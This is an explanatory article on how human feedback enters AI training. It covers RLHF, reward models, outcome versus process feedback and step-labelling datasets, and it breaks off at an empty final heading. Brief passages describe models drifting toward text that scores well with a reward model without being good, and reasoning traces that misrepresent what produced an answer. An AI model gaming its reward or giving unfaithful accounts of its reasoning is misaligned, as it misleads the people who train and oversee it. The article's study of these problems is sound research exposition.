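# Human feedback and the alignment of AI reasoning with human judgement

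## How people's judgements enter AI training, and what "reasoning like a person" can mean

Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgements. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same question, or marks the line where a piece of working goes wrong. The developer then adjusts the system to produce more of what people favoured. Developers usually want a system that does what its users ask and does no harm, but this training also affects how the system reasons. It might come to weigh things as a thoughtful person would. It might instead pick up people's mistakes, or learn to write working that looks right to a busy reader. The result depends heavily on what people look at when they judge, how closely they look, and how much they say about it.

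### From a base model to a reasoning model

Language models are programs that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model is first trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The result is called a base model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows, gives an example of how a base model behaves. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, replies with two sentences that give the president's name and the dates of his terms. All the later training that accounts for this difference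 is called post-training, whether or not it uses human feedback.

The best-known way of bringing people into post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. The modern form of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used video games and simulated robots. The researchers wanted to teach behaviour, such as a backflip, that a person can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or reduce to a formula. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred, called it a tie, or declined to compare. Each choice took three to five seconds.

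Asking a person to score everything the system did would have cost too much, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to predict the contractors' choices, and used its predictions to train the system. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it the backflip.

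Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and called the result InstructGPT. ChatGPT followed later that year with nearly the same recipe. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three stages:

1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
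2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned from the rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer, and to express the prediction as a single score.
3. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

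In the third stage, the reward model scores the language model's output in place of the contractors. The reward model is an imperfect substitute, and a language model trained too hard to raise its score drifts towards text that scores well without being good. Lambert explains that developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model to limit this drift.

The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. The rankings also don't record the contractors' reasons. A contractor may have preferred an answer for its accuracy, its tone or its length, and the ranking used to train the reward model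 doesn't show which.

Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. A reasoning step is one piece of this text, such as setting up an equation or drawing one inference. The boundary between steps is a matter of convention, and in practice it is often a line break.

Reasoning models of this kind learn to a large extent from verifiable rewards. A program checks whether the final number matches the known answer, or whether the code passes its tests, and no person judges the output. Lambert dates the term to the work on Tülu 3 in the autumn of 2024, where this stage was small, at about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made it famous. Its recipe shows how the signals mix:

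- it starts from more than 100,000 filtered samples of reasoning produced by an earlier model;
- it goes through a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems;
- it imitates some 800,000 selected samples, about a quarter of them general queries;
- it finishes with a round that combines automatic checks with reward models for general preferences.

Human judgement is therefore one training signal among several, and in mathematics and programming it may barely affect the reasoning trace. So if a recent model reasons more like a person than its base model did, or less, the cause could be the human feedback, the automatic checks or the imitated samples.

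Researchers also disagree about how much post-training changes a model. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability from the initial training text, and post-training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. If that were right, human feedback could hardly change how a model reasons. Lambert thinks it is wrong, because developers can train a base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and get one that writes long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a range of other reasoning tests. He does accept that light post-training draws out abilities the base model already has.

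### What a judgement covers and how much it says

An example helps explain the remaining terms. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case, but is also positive for 5% of healthy people. If someone chosen at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease? Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive. The chance is therefore 1 in 51, or about 2%. A common mistake is to answer 95%, which ignores how rare the disease is. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

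Suppose a model answers the question with a trace of four lines. A rater, meaning a person who judges AI outputs for training or evaluation, could look only at the final "2%" and mark it right. This is outcome feedback, a judgement of the final answer or of the output as a whole. The rater could instead mark each of the four lines, which is process feedback. The two give different results when a model makes a mistake but still reaches the right answer by luck. If the third line had 5 healthy people testing positive instead of 50, and a second mistake brought the answer back to 2%, outcome feedback would reward the whole solution, while process feedback would mark the third line wrong.

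Granularity is the size of the unit that a rater judges: the whole solution, the third line, or the figure 5 in that line. Richness is how much information the judgement gives about that unit. A rater who writes "5% of 999 is about 50, not 5" gives more information than one who writes "Wrong", because the longer comment identifies the error and how to fix it. The two vary independently, since a rater can write a long comment on a whole essay or put only a tick beside every line.

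Developers can train reward models on either sort of feedback. A process reward model scores each reasoning step and is usually trained on steps labelled correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert points out that these labels show whether a step is correct, but not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. A true but useless step can therefore be labelled correct. An outcome reward model's training labels come only from the final answer, so they don't reflect errors in the middle of a solution that ends correctly. This is true even of the many versions that produce a score at every token.

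### Three meanings of agreement with human judgement

The claim that a model's reasoning agrees with human judgement can mean at least three things. People may approve of the model's steps when they read them. The model may answer as people actually do, mistakes included (behavioural similarity). Or it may reach its decisions through considerations and rules like those a person uses, or would endorse on reflection (cognitive alignment).

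The disease question shows how these differ. Suppose a model writes that the test is wrong 5% of the time, so a positive result must be right 95% of the time, and answers 95%. If most people make the same mistake, the model does well on behavioural similarity, and a hurried rater who shares the mistake approves as well. But if that rater is shown the count of 1,000 people, she will probably abandon the 95%, so the model has not reasoned in a way she endorses. A model that does the count and answers 2% is a poor guide to what people say, and the hurried rater may mark it down, but its reasoning is the kind she would accept after thinking it through.

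A model can also match people's answers without anyone making a mistake, yet reach them by a different process. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which argues for AI that mirrors human reasoning, discusses models of how people would allocate scarce resources such as donor kidneys. Researchers often fit these models by assuming that a person adds up weighted points for each feature of a case. When interviewers asked people how they decided, many instead described rules with thresholds, which might, for example, ignore waiting time until it passes some number of years. A points formula can predict most of such a person's choices and still misrepresent how she makes them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) calls this gap "process misalignment".

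Cognitive alignment is also ambiguous, because the considerations people use are not always the ones they endorse. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who sincerely values educational diversity but in practice gives far more weight to degrees from elite universities. A system trained on the manager's choices would copy this preference. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system to which people delegate decisions should follow the reasoning its users endorse, and describe the target as how a person would reason with enough time and information.

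*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) also argues that fitting AI to observed human behaviour can build in human biases, and can limit its use in scientific discovery by confining it to human perspectives. It proposes "prescriptive" alignment instead, which takes its target from norms rather than observation. This objection applies to the goal of making AI behave like people, but much less to the goal of making it reason in ways people would endorse. Someone still has to find out what people would endorse, though, and a person asked for the first time may not know.

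How closely an AI's reasoning must match a person's is also unsettled. One could describe a person's thinking in terms of her brain activity, the facts she weighs or the principles she applies. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with the factors people consciously consider in a particular decision, since users tend to look for those. They also expect tolerance for differences to vary. In research they cite on military triage, medics were willing to hand decisions to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who put his own group first.

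Faithfulness is a further question under any meaning of "reasoning like a person". A reasoning trace or explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a model has met the disease problem many times in its training text and reproduces the familiar 2%, while also writing out a flawless count of 1,000 people. Raters would approve of every line and endorse the considerations given, but the count played no part in producing the answer. One way to test for this is to change the numbers. If the disease affects one person in ten, the right answer rises to about 69%, and a model that still answers 2% was not relying on its count.

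Real cases are seldom so easy to test. Keswani and colleagues cite Barez and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' traces often diverge from the computations that produce the output, and they note doubts about whether anyone can ever fully assess whether a trace is faithful. They see the same difficulty in models trained on a written list of principles. Such a model can explain a decision by citing a principle that had no influence on it.

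### Why the judgements themselves need study

All of this puts weight on the people who do the judging, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, think the field has paid them too little attention. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe that human judgements are critical at every stage of alignment training, from curating data and learning from preferences to auditing systems and overseeing them at work. Yet the cognitive and social properties of those judgements remain "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks that hold back supervision by people:

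- people's judgements are biased and shift with the context;
- people hold different values and dispute them;
- raters can attend to only so much and get through only so many outputs;
- people are limited in counterfactual reasoning, that is, reasoning about what would have happened if things had been otherwise;
- raters may lack the expertise to check whether an output is right.

Bias is the bottleneck closest to the disease example. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal for cognitive scientists by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists several biases known from decades of research. An irrelevant third option can shift people's preference between two others, a number they have just seen can pull their estimates towards it, and they often settle for the first option that seems good enough. The proposal states that the same biases distort the feedback used to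 train production AI systems, and that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text.

Shared errors are harder to deal with than careless ones. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, and random errors tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate. But if most raters neglect base rates, they err in the same direction, and collecting more ratings only raises the probability the reward model assigns to 95% being the better answer.

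Raters may also lack the expertise to judge a model's output. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. These judges may rely on surface features such as a confident tone. The agenda proposes experiments on several possible remedies: giving more weight to raters who are confident or well calibrated, pooling several people's ratings, and letting raters discuss a case before they decide. Another question in the agenda is whether raters should have more time to reflect, given that slower judgements mean less training data.

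## What different forms of feedback can reveal in theory

To train a reward model, developers have to turn raters' choices into scores. They usually do this with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer has a reward, written r, and the gap between two rewards determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

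When the rewards are equal, the probability that a rater picks A is 0.5. When A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A gap of 3 raises it to 0.95. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged.

### How much one judgement can carry

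Consider a five-step solution to the earlier disease question:

1. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive.
2. The other 999 are healthy, and the test is wrong for 5% of them.
3. So a positive result is right 95% of the time.
4. About 50 of the healthy people test positive.
5. One positive result in 51 comes from an ill person, so the chance is about 2%.

Step 3 is the base-rate mistake, but steps 4 and 5 make no use of it and the final answer is right.

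Information theory measures in bits how much a piece of feedback can convey. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Feedback with N possible results carries at most log2(N) bits.

| Feedback on the solution | Possible results | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison with another solution | 2 | 1 bit |
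| Position of the first wrong step, or "none" | 6 | log2(6), about 2.6 bits |
| "Correct", "neutral" or "incorrect" for every step | 3^5 = 243 | 5 × log2(3), about 7.9 bits |

Feedback reaches these limits only if every result is equally likely and raters never make mistakes. If a model already answers 90% of such questions correctly, a check carries about 0.47 bits on average, because "right" was the expected result. Rater errors reduce the information even more. When two solutions differ in reward by 1, raters pick the worse one 27% of the time. If either solution was equally likely to be the better one, a single comparison therefore gives only about 0.16 bits about which is better. Step labels also overlap in what they reveal, since an error in one step often invalidates the steps that build on it. Some of the 7.9 bits may also concern lines that nobody doubted.

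This solution passes the answer check, so reinforcement learning makes all of it more likely, including the mistake in step 3. In a comparison, a rater might prefer another solution if it avoids the mistake and the rater notices, but the recorded preference wouldn't show that step 3 was the reason. A rater who marks the first error identifies step 3 but doesn't judge steps 4 and 5. Only labels on every step both identify the mistake and confirm that the other steps are sound.

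### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put these and many other kinds of feedback into one framework. They were writing about robots. In their account, a person who gives feedback is choosing from a set of options, and is more likely to choose an option the higher its reward:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all options c′)

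Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always chooses the best. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

To use the framework, a designer has to specify the options a person can choose from and a rule that links each option to some behaviour. For a comparison, both are obvious because the person sees two behaviours and picks one. They are less obvious for other kinds of feedback. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so her choice shows that stopping at that point is better than what the robot was about to do. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside could have pushed it in many other directions, and her push represents the planned path, changed to pass through the arm's new position.

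The available options affect what a choice reveals. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids a rug, her choice reveals something about the rug but nothing about the goal. If she demonstrates a route herself, she chooses it over every other route, including those that never reach the goal, so the robot also learns about the goal. A written correction to a reasoning step is a choice from all the comments the rater might have made, so it can carry far more information than a tick. Jeon and colleagues also sketch a form of feedback close to step marking, in which a person picks out the best stretch of a robot's behaviour.

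A system can use the framework to decide what to ask for next by calculating how much information about the reward each form of feedback is expected to provide. It can weigh this against the time people need to give the feedback. The expected gain can never exceed the limits in the table. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons became better later, for fine adjustment. InstructGPT's training followed the same order.

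The framework has two weak points. First, when the options are implicit, the designer has to guess what they were and may guess wrong. Second, the framework can account for random slips but not for an error that most raters share, because for any positive β the best option is always the most likely choice. If 70% of raters neglect base rates and prefer the answer 95% to the answer 2%, the two-option formula must assign 95% a reward about 0.85 higher.

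Experts make systematic errors too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) give the example of baseball umpires in *The Inversion Problem*, an article on algorithms trained on human behaviour. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider, and an algorithm trained on their calls would learn the oval. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, and they know of no medical algorithm that allows for this.

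A designer who knows how people err can in principle model those errors and correct for them, but the correction is only as good as that model. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

### Whether final outcomes are enough

Checking one answer can't expose a bad step, but checking thousands might, if solutions that contain that kind of step fail more often. This depends on how closely the answer is tied to the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result for models that write out their thinking before they predict an outcome. If the predictions are usually right, no shortcut would have produced them, and the outcome depends tightly on which steps are correct, then the thinking must contain information about the steps. If the outcome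 depends only loosely on the steps, the thinking may not contain that information. In the disease solution, as long as later steps ignore step 3, solutions with that mistake succeed as often as solutions without it, so no number of answer checks will reveal it.

Where steps do affect the outcome, the question is how much more data a learner needs without step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) challenges the conventional view that it needs far more. That view comes from a worry about coverage, which is whether solutions from one model include enough to estimate how well a different model would do. Suppose a solution has five steps, with the same ten options at each step whatever came before. With step labels, the data need to include each of the 50 options. With only a total mark for each solution, the data seem to need all 100,000 combinations.

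Jia and colleagues proved that coverage of the individual steps is enough in both cases. Their method finds step scores whose sums best match the total marks, fills in the missing step labels with these scores, and then trains as usual. With high probability, the error in the estimated average mark of a new model is no more than a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of marked solutions, |R| is the number of candidate scoring functions and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the new model takes any step, in a given situation, more often than the old one did. Four times as many solutions halve the bound. If solutions become twice as long and nothing else changes, the learner needs eight times as many of them. That is a real cost, but much milder than the exponential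 growth people had feared.

Scores fitted to total marks can be wrong for individual steps. For example, the fitted score could be a point too high on step 2 and a point too low on step 4, and the total would still match. If the data also contain solutions that follow the same step 2 with a different step 4, some totals will be wrong, and correcting them will improve the fit. But if the two steps always occur together, in both the data and the new model's solutions, the error never affects a total. The guarantee therefore covers only total marks, and a learner could use outcome data to pick the better model without being able to tell which step in a solution was at fault.

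The theorem also makes assumptions that reasoning traces may not meet. It assumes that the learner works from a fixed collection of solutions, that the candidate scoring functions include the true one and, more importantly, that the total mark is the sum of the marks the steps deserve. At one point per correct step, the disease solution deserves four out of five, but it gets full marks from the answer check. A developer could satisfy the last assumption by putting the whole reward on the final answer, but the guarantee would then cover only right answers, and step 3 would lose no marks.

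Coverage is the other difficulty. In the usual description of a language model, the situation at each token includes all the text so far. Two solutions that differ in one early word never share a situation again, so covering the steps is no easier than covering whole solutions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their result helps most where different routes lead to the same situation, as in some robotics tasks.

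Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to learners that gather new data as they train. Outcome feedback was again almost as efficient as step feedback, provided that a single distribution of data could cover everything the candidate models might do. But outcome feedback can be far less efficient even when a solution is short. They constructed a two-step task, with rewards that depend on d parameters, where a known method using step feedback needs a number of attempts that grows roughly with d², while any method using only outcomes needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

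Long solutions can also make it harder to judge early steps from the final result. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models reasoning chains and factory lines as sequences in which each stage blurs the difference between good and bad work at earlier stages. If at most 85% of the signal survives each stage, at most about 20% survives ten. In one example, a semiconductor process has 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. At 85%, final tests can assess only about the last 47 stages, so the manufacturer needs at least one inspection along the way. At 90%, final tests could assess up to 72 stages, so they are enough by themselves. For language models, the rate depends partly on how much randomness developers allow when the model picks its next words, because more varied continuations make an outcome harder to trace to an early step.

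Emadi also questions whether step marks should be added up at all. A proof is valid only if every step is. A chain of 100 steps, each right 99% of the time, has 99 correct steps on average but is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. Training on the sum can therefore favour chains that are mostly correct but invalid.

The results of Emadi and of Jia and colleagues are compatible. In Emadi's setting, the coverage factor C grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so the theorem isn't useful there. The theory doesn't establish which setting is closer to a language model working through a problem, and measuring what step labels add requires training experiments.

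### Which answer is better, and by how much

A comparison records which answer was preferred, but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that this omission matters. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, where one gives better medical advice and the other writes a better-worded letter. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other about the letter. Their comparison data are identical, so any training method that uses only these data will choose the same model for both, and one developer will get the model she likes less.

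The Bradley-Terry formula infers how strongly raters prefer an answer from how often they choose it, assuming that they choose a much better answer more consistently. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with an obvious misspelling, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so there is no frequency to work from.

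The shape of the curve makes this worse. A reward gap of 5 gives a probability of 99.3% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, so telling them apart takes a great many ratings. When Jia and colleagues extended their theorem to comparisons, the bound gained a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which they attribute to the Bradley-Terry model itself.

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected these amounts from five raters for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The raters reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The amounts are hypothetical, since nobody actually paid.

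The theorem rules out a method that is always right, but a method using only choices was right most of the time in one test. Raters gave both kinds of feedback on three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Standard DPO, which uses only the choices, picked the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, and a version that also used the amounts picked it in 90%.

The gains were smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on the full dataset. The versions trained with and without the stated amounts favoured the better answer about equally often, in 51.6% and 51.1% of cases. Weighting each case by its stated amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On matters of style, the version trained with the amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. Whitfill and Slocum take this as a sign that it concentrates on what matters more to people. That is plausible, though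 weighting cases by the amounts naturally favours the version trained on them.

### The same choices from different rules

Knowing how much better a person finds one answer than another still doesn't reveal why. Suppose a doctor must decide which of two patients receives a treatment. Each patient is written as (years gained, dependants), so (10, 0) is a patient who would gain ten years of life and has no dependants. The doctor might follow either of two rules. Under Rule A, she adds the years to twice the number of dependants and treats the patient with the higher score. Under Rule B, she treats the patient who would gain more years, unless the gap is under three years, in which case she treats the one with more dependants.

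| Patients | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (4, 1) | 10 against 6: treats (10, 0) | Gap of 6 years: treats (10, 0) |
| (6, 0) or (5, 2) | 6 against 9: treats (5, 2) | Gap of 1 year: treats (5, 2) |
| (10, 0) or (6, 3) | 10 against 12: treats (6, 3) | Gap of 4 years: treats (10, 0) |

A developer could record the doctor's choices in the top two rows any number of times without learning which rule she uses. If she uses Rule B, a model that had learned Rule A would predict her choices perfectly on those pairs, but given (10, 0) and (6, 3), it would treat the patient she would not have chosen. In the previous section's terms, the model would have behavioural similarity on the tested cases without cognitive alignment.

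The developer could ask the doctor to choose between (10, 0) and (6, 3), but if she treats (10, 0), as Rule B requires, that would not rule out a points rule. A rule that gives each dependant 1.2 points instead of 2 scores the patients 10 and 9.6, so it makes the same choice, and it also agrees with her on the other two pairs. A better question would compare (10, 0) with (6, 8). If she still treats (10, 0), each dependant must be worth less than half a point to her. But when she treated (5, 2) over (6, 0), each dependant had to be worth more than half a point, so no fixed number of points per dependant fits both choices.

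Even then, the developer wouldn't know whether her threshold was two years, three or four. People also make mistakes, so a single choice is weak evidence. Asking her directly would be quicker, and in interviews about kidney allocation, many people described rules with thresholds.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind of task an inversion problem, because the goal is to learn about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement, from data that record only behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander can turn echo times into distances because we know how sound travels through water. Without that knowledge, more echoes wouldn't help. Similarly, more behavioural data may improve predictions of what people will do but still leave their mental states unclear. Their main examples involve people who act against their own wishes, such as someone who eats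 every crisp in the cupboard but wishes there were fewer. The doctor, by contrast, makes no mistakes, but we still can't tell from her choices how she reaches them.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting several kinds of behaviour, some more deliberate than others, and using a small amount of careful data to interpret a large amount of quick data. They describe an audit of Facebook in which the main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another ethnic or religious group. In a survey, users seemed to value posts from both groups equally. The survey was expensive, but it showed which variable a developer would have to record and correct for at scale.

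A developer could apply this to AI feedback by collecting a few thousand explained decisions or step-by-step judgements and using them to interpret millions of quick comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no existing formal methods that combine psychology and machine learning in this way. The developer would also need to check the explanations, because people can be wrong about how they made a decision.

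## Labelling studies: how people judge reasoning step by step

Labelling every step can give far more information than checking the final answer, but only if raters can judge steps accurately. Before collecting labels, researchers have to decide how to divide the reasoning into steps, which labels raters may use, and whether raters continue after the first error. They also need raters who can follow the reasoning and a way to settle disagreements between them. These choices all affect what the labels mean.

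### Splitting a trace into steps

The easiest way to get clear steps is to have the model separate them as it writes. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a version of GPT-4 to put each step of a maths solution on its own line. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) used a prompt that told models to number their steps and cite the documents they were based on.

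Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-BEN*, used solutions from 15 models, which divided their reasoning into steps differently. Some wrote short, logically incomplete steps, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. Sun and colleagues asked another language model to insert new breaks without changing the words. In a manual check of 360 solutions, the steps were more even than before. The model altered under 1% of solutions, and they dropped any whose final answer had changed.

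Reasoning models write much longer traces. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) split traces from DeepSeek-R1 at paragraph breaks and labelled the kind of thinking in each paragraph, such as deduction or self-checking. About 82% of paragraphs received exactly one label, so a paragraph is a reasonable unit. Splitting by sentence produced 1.63 times as many units but similar overall patterns. But 931 traces on problems from a US school mathematics competition contained 177,687 paragraphs, about 190 each. The researchers labelled 30 traces themselves, containing 9,841 paragraphs, and used a model to label the rest.

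### PRM800K

The best-known collection of step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built from solutions to competition mathematics problems. After filtering, it has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Raters gave each step one of three labels:

- Neutral: the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify.
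- Positive: the step meets all these conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Negative: everything else.

In the disease question, a step that only repeats that one person in 1,000 has the disease would be neutral. "About 50 of the healthy people test positive" would be positive, and "so a positive result is right 95% of the time" would be negative. The definition also makes a correct step negative if its calculation is hard to verify, so the label depends partly on what a rater can follow.

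Neutral steps were the main source of ambiguity. Elsewhere in the paper, Lightman and colleagues say "neutral" is for unclear cases, such as a step that is subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. This doesn't quite match the written instructions. A misleading step is arguably not reasonable, which would make it negative under those instructions, and a line that repeats the question isn't unclear. The researchers kept the label because it let them decide later whether to count such steps as good or bad.

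Raters labelled solutions in two phases. In the first, a rater saw several possible next steps at each point in a solution and labelled them all. If all were negative, the rater could write a better step. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. This was slow. Many alternatives were nearly the same, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were sensible but made hardly any progress. The first phase produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total.

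In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and raters stopped at the first step they labelled negative. The researchers mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong final answers. In this phase, 13% of the solutions ended correctly, compared with 85% in the first. Even so, 74% of the labelled steps were correct, because raters also labelled the good steps before an error.

Raters could see the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. Lightman and colleagues didn't show them a worked solution because it might bias them towards one approach. To join the second phase, each rater labelled 30 test questions and needed at least 75% agreement with the researchers, who had already marked the steps that someone could reasonably call incorrect. In each of the second phase's ten rounds, the researchers mixed in 10 to 20 more test problems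 without warning. They removed raters whose quality had fallen too far and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

### Whether to continue after the first error

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling each solution at the first error for two reasons. This made the comparison with outcome feedback simpler, since both kinds of feedback then give the same information about a correct solution. It also kept labelling costs similar, because when a problem has no easily checked answer, a rater can establish that a solution is wrong only by finding a mistake in it.

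Sun and colleagues add that a step built on an earlier error is hard to classify. If a solution gets 5 where it should have 50, and then correctly adds 1 to make 6, it is unclear whether the addition counts as an error. Their dataset, LSR-Ben, follows the design of ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. In ProcessBench, experts mark either the first wrong step or the whole solution as error-free. Its solutions come from 12 models and average about seven steps. LSR-Ben covers science and logic instead, with nearly 14 steps per solution. Its raters also classify the first error as one of knowledge, fact, calculation, logic or something else, and record its cause.

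A rater who stops early misses any good steps that follow, such as the two sound steps at the end of the five-step disease solution. The rater also misses any later step in which the model corrects itself. According to the passage in one example from Pham and colleagues, someone commits fraud if he sells an item he knows to be defective while telling the buyer it is sound. Wilton sells a bicycle with bad brakes while "knowing very little about its condition". The model's first step accepts that this was fraud. Its second step corrects this on the grounds that Wilton may not have known about the brakes, and the model goes on to the right answer.

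### GRACE and its form

Raters for GRACE label every step. They can do this because their task is different: they judge whether the supplied documents support the step. Pham and colleagues call a supported step "faithful", but this label does not measure whether the trace reflects what produced the answer. A true step can also be unfaithful. For example, one model correctly wrote that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, but the raters marked the step unfaithful because none of the documents included this fact.

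The rater works on a web page with three panels. On the left are the documents, the question and the correct answer, and in the middle is the model's reasoning in numbered steps. On the right is a form for the selected step:

1. The rater marks the step faithful or unfaithful.
2. If it is unfaithful, the rater picks one of four error categories.
3. The rater writes an explanation of the error.
4. The rater gives a confidence rating on a five-point scale.

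Raters can also tag a step as difficult, flag it for a second opinion, or skip a trace that makes no sense. The form therefore collects both fine-grained and rich feedback, as the first section uses those terms.

The error categories depend on the task. For logic questions, they are reversing a relationship, misreading the argument, breaking a stated rule and claiming too much. For example, one passage said that "almost all" advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas, but a model concluded that all of them do. For questions that combine facts from several documents, the categories are unsupported claims, contradictions, mixed-up facts and missed evidence.

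Pham and colleagues found these categories by having a language model criticise steps freely, grouping more than 30,000 of its criticisms by similarity, and merging the groups by hand. Repeating this with a different model produced the same eight categories, but with different boundaries. When they sorted the second model's criticisms into the original groups, reversed relationships accounted for 13% of the logic errors instead of 26%.

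In REVEAL, an earlier dataset by Jacovi and colleagues (2024), people also judged whether evidence supported each step. They chose among four labels for how well the evidence supported a factual step, and judged separately whether the logic was correct. According to Pham and colleagues, the models answered from memory, and the REVEAL researchers searched Wikipedia for evidence afterwards. An "unsupported" label may therefore mean only that the search missed the right page.

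### Settling disagreements

For GRACE, Pham and colleagues recruited four raters with bachelor's degrees and some knowledge of how language models reason. The raters worked in pairs, with both members labelling the same traces independently. When a pair disagreed, a fifth person with research experience discussed the conflict with them and decided.

Sun and colleagues had three people label each solution. Raters for the science questions held degrees in the subject, and all raters had to pass a test. If the three disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons, and could either accept another rater's label or argue against it. In a second round, they read the objections to their own labels and decided whether to change them. If all three still gave different labels, Sun and colleagues discarded the solution.

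Each rater took about 10 minutes per solution and earned $2 for each one. Three raters labelled each of the 3,595 solutions in the final dataset, which comes to about 1,800 hours and $21,600, excluding discarded work.

| | Lightman and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | PRM800K | LSR-Ben | GRACE test set |
| Subject | Mathematics | Science and logic | Questions about supplied documents |
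| What raters record | One of three labels per step, up to the first error | First wrong step, error type and reason | Label for every step; category and explanation for errors; confidence |
| Size | About 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions | 3,595 solutions | 2,044 steps in 437 traces |
| Agreement | At least 75% with researchers, to qualify | All three raters agreed on 72–92% of solutions, depending on the subject | Kappa of 0.82 on faithfulness and 0.75 on category |

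### What kappa measures

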